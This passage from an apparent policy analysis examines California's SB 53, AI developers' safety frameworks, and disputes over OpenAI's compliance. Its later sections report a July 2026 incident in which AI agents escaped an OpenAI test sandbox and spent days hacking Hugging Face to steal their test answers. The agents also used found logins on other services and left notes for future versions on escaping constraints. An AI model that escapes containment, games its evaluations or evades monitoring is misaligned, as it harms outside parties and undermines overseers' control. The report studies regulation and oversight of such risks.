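One possible approach comes from California's Civil Code, under which courts read an unclear contract against the party that caused the uncertainty if other methods fail to settle its meaning. OpenAI could object that a framework isn't a contract, and that the state should not fine anyone without fair warning of what the law prohibits. Fair warning is usually a strong defense, but it is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself and could have clarified it at any time.

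Federal courts face a similar problem when government agencies interpret their own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves, and not if the agency adopted its reading as a convenient position for a lawsuit. A private company has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, but the test is still useful. OpenAI published its reading with the model, before the Midas Project complained, which helps its case. But the company "recently realized" the problem just before releasing a model that made the question matter, and it has no earlier practice to point to because it had never rated a model High for cybersecurity.

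A court would first have to confirm that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 made binding. The Midas Project assumed it was, and OpenAI's reported reply addressed what the document meant, not whether it applied. OpenAI named a different document as its SB 53 framework in May 2026, but that could not undo any breach in February.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is less useful in this dispute than it would be against a company that hid what it did. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the framework, its lack of good autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring on the day of the release, so it would be hard to show that the system card misled anyone about them. Its later claim to have complied would be false if the Midas Project's reading is correct. But the law excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a mistaken claim about a framework is easier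 to defend when the framework is ambiguous.

OpenAI could have avoided nearly all of this dispute by amending the entry on February 4, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project similarly argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

### How anyone finds out about a breach

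The Midas Project found the alleged breach in less than a week by comparing two public documents, the framework and the system card. SB 53 makes this kind of check possible for every large developer.

Outside scrutiny worked, however, because OpenAI had been fairly candid. If the company had left out its note and its remarks on monitoring, outsiders would have had much less evidence. They can compare documents, but they can't see what happens inside the company, and the disputed safeguards concern internal use. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could check, although OpenAI would choose the auditor. Until those audits begin, employees are best placed to notice a breach.

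California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the law, such incidents are mostly events that have already hurt someone. The definition plainly includes people who test models for catastrophic dangers or run incident response. It probably excludes most engineers, product managers and salespeople, and it does not mention contractors. If Alder had 4,000 employees and 60 of them did this work, the definition would cover 1.5 percent of its staff. Alder also writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who is "responsible" for what. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

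A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers anyone who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the government or a manager. An OpenAI engineer who believed the company had broken its framework could rely on that law. The narrow definition matters most when a danger involves no violation. Cedar can sell a dangerous model without breaking its framework, because no current model could cross its biological threshold. A risk assessor at Cedar could safely warn the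 attorney general about the danger, but a programmer who saw it might have no violation to report, and so no clear protection.

The law also protects a covered employee's reports only when they go to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, watchdogs such as the Midas Project, or outside evaluators. A safety researcher at OpenAI who took a concern only to METR, one of the company's outside evaluators, would not have this law's protection.

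## What companies wrote once their frameworks became binding

OpenAI wrote the entry at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in April 2025, before California passed SB 53. Since then, OpenAI and four of its main competitors have written new frameworks or rewritten old ones, knowing that a state could fine them for a breach. If being legally bound makes companies promise less, the new versions should be weaker than the ones they replaced, or weaker than what the companies still promise voluntarily.

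The second part of that prediction fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. Each wrote a separate document for regulators and kept its more detailed promises outside it. The prediction fits Google DeepMind and Meta less well, because their 2026 frameworks are stricter than the old ones in several respects.

### Five companies' promises

xAI (2025) last updated its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. For Anthropic, the table describes the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains the company's most detailed promises but is not its binding document.

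| | Anthropic (RSP, 2026) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding under SB 53? | No, a separate document is | Yes | Apparently | Apparently | Yes |
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some dangers | Moderate, high or critical, judged against attack scenarios | Maximum rates of dangerous and dishonest answers |
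| Safeguards tied to them | Current filters, access limits and security for chemical and biological risks | "Appropriate" ones, not specified by tier | Recommended security levels; other safeguards chosen case by case | Whatever reduces the risk to moderate | Refusals, filters and safety training |
| Duty to halt | No general duty since February 2026 | No release above acceptable risk | Release depends on Google finding the risk acceptable | No release, or further development of a critical model, until safeguards work | May shut down a system that makes a catastrophe likelier |
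| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures; risk reports in some cases | May consult experts | As needed | Where appropriate | May give outside testers access |
| Amendment | Public changelog | Board-level oversight; changelog within 30 days | Periodic review | Review at least yearly | Continual |
| Competitor clause | Yes | Not here, but in its voluntary framework | Yes | None in its thresholds or release rules | None stated |
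| Key verbs | "Will" for current safeguards, "strive" for stronger ones | Present tense; "may" for outside experts | "Will" for assessments, "may" for many details | Mostly "will" | "May" for publication and emergencies |

The verbs matter because a company that writes it "may" publish its test results does not break its framework by keeping them secret. The law itself, SB 53, would still require a transparency report.

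OpenAI's use of the present tense is harder to interpret. The company writes that a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed", which a court would probably treat as a commitment because SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach and then follow it. But OpenAI also writes that, out of caution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This describes past conduct and does not clearly commit the company to doing the same in future.

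Numerical limits make a framework easier to check, but not necessarily strict. xAI requires a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI first published this limit in August 2025 and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

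xAI's December framework keeps the same limit. It also allows that the benefits of some kinds of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so xAI could defend a similar release today without amending the framework.

### Anthropic's separate document for regulators

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document rather than using its existing RSP, the oldest framework in the industry.

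Anthropic said the new document would serve "as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". California's attorney general can therefore seek a fine if Anthropic disregards the compliance framework, but not simply because it breaks a promise in the RSP. A false claim to have followed the RSP could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

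Anthropic says its compliance framework sets out tiers for judging a model's abilities and explains "our approach to mitigations", which is close to the minimum the statute requires. Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's work, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP and says it attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

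The evidence doesn't fully support the accusation about motive. A company might reasonably want one stable document for regulators and another in which it can experiment, and Anthropic said the RSP would set out best practices even where they went beyond the law. But keeping detailed promises out of the binding document clearly reduces the legal risk, as Anthropic's own experience shows. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted several small failures, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and running others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

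Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility". If the RSP had been binding under SB 53, the three-day delay alone could have led to a fine of up to $1 million. A company that had reviewed such lapses would be wary of putting a testing schedule into a binding framework.

The binding document does cover more kinds of risk, though. The February 2026 version of the RSP dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to hacking. The compliance framework still covers all three, and more or less has to, because they are part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's later list of its voluntary commitments adds harmful manipulation to the dangers the compliance framework covers. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, but the EU's code of practice does.

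### The end of the promise to pause

When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices "as competition intensifies". About two months later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause.

The new version no longer describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. As GovAI explains, it also weakened several related promises:

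- Protection of model weights against theft by foreign governments became a recommendation for the whole industry, not something Anthropic promises to do alone.
- The policy now specifies safeguards only for the next level of ability, not the next two.
- Anthropic no longer promises a formal case that it has reduced the risks of a model able to automate much of its research.

The last change came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Under the old policy, the company had to make this case once a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new RSP replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had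 not ignored the problem, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. It also promised a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. In April, a further revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

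Anthropic's main reason was pressure from the AI race. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model was dangerous could have forced a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but his argument is serious and applies to any framework in which a bad test result triggers a burdensome duty.

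Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. But the old promise was weaker than most people thought. GovAI points out that a footnote had always contained an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to cross one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, which is a fair reason to trust its new promises less.

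GovAI's researchers first disliked the revision but came to view it more favorably. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it would not follow in practice. But they also saw a drawback. Releasing a model after promising to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to step in. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway, it will not cause the same alarm.

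They also answered Anthropic's argument about competition by saying that a company that believes it cannot pause alone should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In December 2025, Anthropic asked Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026, it was proposing federal duties that included testing for catastrophic risk and licensing of outside evaluators, and arguing that Congress should not override state laws with anything weaker. This considerable change makes the appeal to collective action more credible.

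The RSP was already outside SB 53, so none of this looks like an attempt to escape the law. Even if the RSP had been the binding document, Anthropic could have amended it on the same day to remove the promise and published much the same explanation within 30 days.

### OpenAI follows the same pattern

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's code. When it announced the document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

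The two documents overlap in places. In both, for example, an important threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. They differ in how specifically they describe the safeguards that follow. The Preparedness Framework contains entries that "require" particular kinds of safeguards at particular levels, and one of those entries led to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In the new document, OpenAI says it applies "appropriate" safeguards but does not list which ones each tier requires. The new document's tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and it sets none for manipulation.

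OpenAI named this document as its SB 53 framework less than four months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the old one. The sequence is consistent with OpenAI having learned that specific promises are dangerous. But OpenAI also needed a public summary for Europe, and its rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk is fairly clear.

The attorney general might still try to enforce the older document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions. A court could find that this appendix had become part of the binding text. It would be harder for a court to find that the whole Preparedness Framework had, because OpenAI says plainly which document is for SB 53.

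### Google DeepMind and Meta became more specific

Google DeepMind updated its existing framework and did not write a separate document for regulators. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher compared the April 2026 version with earlier ones and judged it a meaningful improvement. The framework now has "tracked" levels that call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model becomes capable of severe harm. Google also raised its recommended security standard, adding measures such as dedicated teams to watch for insider threats and drills that simulate well-funded attackers.

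The same researcher found that outside accountability was still limited and that the new section on governance didn't specify who could block a release. Google can also accept less security than the standard specifies if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

Another change gives Google more discretion over when to reassess a model. Gallagher reports that on February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time called for a new risk evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied and that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe.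 Under the April version, a big jump in performance requires a full reassessment only if Google believes the jump could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

Meta called its new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and the framework's text largely supports this. The framework covers loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. Meta promises to publish a report on each major release with its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. The framework describes some tests in enough detail for an outsider to check. For example, if a model solves at least 75 percent of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not release it until it has passed harder tests.

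Some of Meta's numbers are less reassuring. Its example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of the questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and at least 40 percent when testers use standard tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could meet that second threshold even if 60 percent of the attacks succeeded.

Meta also softened its language on halting development. Under its earlier framework, it would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The new framework lets development proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". The two rules might have the same effect in practice, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

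The Future of Life Institute found gaps in all five companies' frameworks, but those gaps don't show whether the law made the texts weaker or stronger. GovAI's comparisons of old and new versions are more useful for judging that, though each covers one company and relies on close reading rather than scores.

### Clauses about competitors

Three of the five companies have stated in public documents that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do, though the details differ considerably.

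Under its old RSP, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could reduce them if rivals did not match them. Under the current version, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, as long as the cost is similar. That promise could raise standards, but only if a rival adopts better safeguards first.

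In April 2025, OpenAI put a clause in its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. OpenAI's binding document of May 2026 has no such clause. The prediction implies the opposite, since a company worried about fines would want the exception in the document it can be fined for violating. OpenAI may have left the clause out because it would be hard to justify under the EU's code, or because the company already decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

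Google's clause is part of its test for accepting a risk. When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it considers how capable and well protected other public models are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

Alder might make the same argument to the EU's AI Office. If its framework used Google's wording, Alder could cite Birch's poorly protected model as a reason to release a similar one with a weak filter.

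Meta's wording would make this harder. Meta tracks catastrophic outcomes that attackers could not achieve using existing tools without general-purpose AI, so if Alder used that definition, Birch's release would not remove the danger from its list. OpenAI similarly measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Such fixed baselines prevent one company's release from making the next one look harmless, at least when a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

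### How much the law changed

Some of the new text clearly comes from SB 53. xAI copies the statute's definition of catastrophic risk in full. OpenAI uses the statute's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and its 30-day deadline for publishing changes. Meta promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Its planned whistleblower channel covers dangers to the public that are "specific and substantial", a phrase from the act.

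The law also seems to have made xAI more punctual. According to Gallagher, xAI published its first complete framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the voluntary Seoul commitments. It finished its SB 53 framework before the legal deadline. All five companies had some kind of framework before the law took effect, so xAI is about the closest any of them comes to publishing only because the law required it.

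Other changes have better explanations than SB 53. The competitor clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI are older than the law. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like the RSP "once they become inconvenient", which could happen without any law. Frameworks had also begun to cover new dangers earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or self-replication during 2025.

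Industry practice also influenced the laws. CSIS found that the only state proposals to become law were modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. A framework can therefore resemble SB 53 because the law itself is similar to earlier frameworks.

The evidence doesn't show what caused most of the remaining changes. Google and Meta published their revisions in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect and four months before the EU could enforce its rules. Meta was also launching a new model, Muse Spark, at the time. Models across the industry were becoming more capable, which alone gave companies a reason to write more detailed safeguards. There is also no comparable group of leading developers outside these laws to show what the others would have written without them.

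Legal force most clearly affected where companies put their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their detailed frameworks when the law took effect, but made a less specific document the binding one. This supports a narrower version of the prediction, that companies will still make ambitious promises but put them in documents the attorney general cannot easily enforce.

### Could a vague promise still stop a release?

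Once a promise is binding, even a vague one might affect what a company releases. Suppose OpenAI found just before launch that a new model had deceived its testers and gone beyond its authorized tasks. Both problems fall under loss of control, one of the dangers the Frontier Governance Framework covers. If OpenAI judged the remaining risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, it would break a binding promise, and anyone inside the company who wanted to delay the release could point this out.

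But SB 53 would probably not force a delay. OpenAI's tiers for this danger are mostly exploratory, and the company decides what risk it will accept, so it could probably call the release compliant. A $1 million fine would also be small compared with the value of launching a flagship model on time.

OpenAI would have stronger reasons than SB 53 to be careful. The EU can impose much larger fines, and customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. If OpenAI held the model back, outsiders would struggle to tell whether SB 53 had played any part.

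## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and California's proposals for state-set standards

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the legislature's concerns, but OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. Over the next four months, the attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, and Governor Newsom proposed that the state set minimum safety standards itself.

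### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well an agent could hack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states described the incident in a letter to OpenAI, relying on press reports and Hugging Face's own account. They wrote that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Developers have a reason to do this in such a test, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But with the filters off, the isolation of the test environment was a crucial protection, and it failed. The agent got out through a software flaw, reached the internet, and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to its own test. It took more than 17,000 actions, and also used logins it had found online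 to enter four other services.

According to the letter, OpenAI realized that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had caused it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added a few more details.

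OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agent's behavior as unsafe. This means the company had run the model without those guardrails, even though it was more capable than any model it sold.

There were warning signs before the intrusion. The attorneys general cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

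### Why OpenAI did not have to report the hack

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

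The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four parts, and an event has to fit only one.

| What makes an incident critical | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The agent carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but did nothing close to the required harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
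| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three parts apply only if someone was hurt or the damage was enormous, so an agent could break into a hundred companies and read all their files without meeting any of the three.

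The fourth part is the only one that could have covered the hack, because it requires no injury. But it also requires deception, and leaving through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. Stealing the answers to a test is more clearly deceptive, but OpenAI could argue that this would have misled the company about a score and did not subvert its controls or monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations is of limited help to OpenAI because it applies to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the agent would deceive OpenAI and escape. The exclusion sensibly spares labs from reporting an emergency every time they deliberately provoke deception in a controlled experiment. But if it covered everything that happened during a test, developers could ignore some of the most alarming behavior of unreleased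 models.

The hack seems to have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the agent could attack outside companies for days without its developer noticing. OpenAI could argue that the risk existed only while the filters were off. The state's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the deception requirement, but the law could be read differently.

The public would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information about them, starting in 2027. People learned about the hack because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

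### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53 penalizes developers separately for failing to report an incident and for failing to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI could have violated its framework even though it had no incident to report.

By July, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework it had named in May. Its clearest rule is that a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed". But SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. If OpenAI uses the word in the same sense, an internal test cannot break this rule, whatever the outcome.

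The attorney general would have to rely instead on OpenAI's promises about security and internal use, which mainly commit it to "appropriate" safeguards. The attorney general could easily argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not appropriate, because the company ran a hacking agent without its usual filters, in an environment that was not properly isolated, and missed the attack while it was happening. OpenAI could reply that it reasonably believed the environment was secure and had never promised that its safeguards would work every time.

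The dispute would be about whether OpenAI had been careful enough, much like an ordinary negligence case. A more specific promise would make the case simpler. If Alder's framework said that before every hacking test an outside engineer would confirm that the test environment was isolated, the attorney general would only need to find out whether the engineer had done so.

OpenAI's technical report describes plans to strengthen the security of its research systems, test them regularly, monitor its models' written reasoning and centralize its response to incidents. Unless OpenAI adds these measures to the document it designated as its SB 53 framework, it can drop them later without breaking its duty to comply with that framework.

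### The attorneys general turn to older laws

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3 that it might have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. None of them came from California, New York or Illinois, so none had a framework law to enforce. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions and employees' complaints about testing, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

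They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to comply. The request partly conflicts with the purpose of a safety framework, because a developer that stops testing for dangerous abilities can't tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Letting the tests resume once OpenAI showed it could run them safely makes the request more reasonable, but they did not explain what evidence would be enough.

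California's attorney general went further, issuing the subpoena in September and filing the lawsuit in November. Both rest on general powers much older than SB 53. State law lets the attorney general demand documents and testimony before filing a case, which partly makes up for the lack of inspections in SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and allows an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Under public nuisance law, a court can order a company to end a condition that harms the community.

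SB 53 leaves these powers intact because its duties add to those in other laws. Under these powers, the attorney general would not have to prove that OpenAI broke a framework and could ask a court to change how the company runs its tests, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The outcome would be uncertain, however, because courts have little experience deciding whether careless AI testing is a public nuisance, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature chose not to prohibit what happened when it recently wrote a law on catastrophic AI risk.

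The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI disregarded its internal policies. If a court treats disregarding such policies as an unfair business practice, developers may gain less by keeping their detailed promises out of their SB 53 frameworks.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team called on California to amend SB 53. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, which the company had not supported until Newsom signed it. OpenAI had lobbied against the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

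OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining serious incidents to include conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Dropping that requirement is more important than extending the law to unreleased models, because SB 53's reporting duty already covers internal use, and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved it. But OpenAI's definition is still narrow. It apparently wouldn't cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's monitoring software and copied itself to a server it had rented, as long as the agent didn't touch anyone else's confidential information.

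People disagreed about why OpenAI had changed its position. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, which he saw as consistent with their benefiting OpenAI.

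The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. A rule with SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups but cover Google, Anthropic and xAI, and it is not obvious that compliance costs would deter those companies.

The Next Web relayed a more cynical reading from Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework in February, found the company's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release.

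A simpler explanation may be commercial self-interest. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had paused some training, so it had a reason to want its rivals to bear the same burden. Even so, that motive would lead it to support a useful rule.

The request had little chance because it came only ten days before California's legislative session ended. In mid-September, Newsom was still asking state agencies how to expand incident reporting. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed.

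### Two laws on auditors

Newsom did sign two related bills from that session. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

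While the legislature was considering this system, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a version with two levels of standards, both written by a new state commission. The minimum standards would cover whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards would cover whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. Auditors who qualified as independent verification organizations could assess an AI system against the advanced standards.

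The two levels resemble a compliance audit and an adequacy review. An ordinary auditor could confirm that Cedar had followed its framework, while a verification organization could point out that Cedar's biological threshold, which no current model could cross, was far from best practice.

But Cedar would have to hire an auditor first, and neither law appears to place a general duty on frontier developers to do so. In September, Newsom was still asking for advice on how to require independent verification of SB 53 frameworks. From 2028, Illinois will require independent verification of developers' compliance with their frameworks.

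### The November report

Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 directing two state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. Some of the order's ideas, including a "kill switch" to shut off models in an emergency, came from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the order, Newsom also asked how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and how to make the companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

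The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published on November 18 after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes its main proposals. Under these, California would set minimum safety standards for every AI developer instead of leaving that to the industry. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

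These are recommendations, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it could have done about the Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers follow their own frameworks (SB 53) | In force | Allowed a fine if OpenAI broke its own promises |
| Auditor registry and verification organizations (AB 1405, SB 813) | Enacted in 2026 | Little, unless OpenAI had hired an auditor |
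| State baseline standards | Recommended | Required proof of isolation before hacking tests |
| Mandatory independent testing | Recommended | Given an outsider a chance to find the flaw |
| Wider incident reporting | Recommended | Required OpenAI to tell the state |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommended | Stopped the agent, once someone knew whose it was |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommended | Nothing directly |

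The shutdown power would have been of limited use in July, because California could not have ordered OpenAI to stop an agent that OpenAI did not know was loose. Using the power would first have required better monitoring and faster reporting.

### What would remain of self-written frameworks

The proposals build on SB 53, and the governor's summary does not suggest repealing the duty to write a framework. Alder could still choose its own tests, set stricter thresholds than the state required, and try new safeguards. It would also have to keep its promises, including any that went beyond the state's requirements.

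Under a state-set baseline, a developer could no longer promise almost nothing. If the baseline required an effective filter on any model that gave amateurs substantial help with a dangerous virus, Birch could not satisfy the law by promising to "consider appropriate safeguards". Cedar could keep the absurd threshold in its framework but would still need the filter. Alder could not avoid the requirement by amending its framework the night before a release. This is close to the scheme Braithwaite proposed in 1982.

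A company would also no longer be the only judge of its models, because outsiders would test them and the state could overrule its decision to keep one running. The shutdown protocols would combine the two approaches, since each company would write its own protocol, someone else would verify it, and the state could order the company to use it.

How much of this would happen depends on how specific the standards are. If the baseline only required every company to have "reasonable" thresholds, most of the arguments about vague frameworks would continue as arguments about a vague regulation.

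### Objections to the plan

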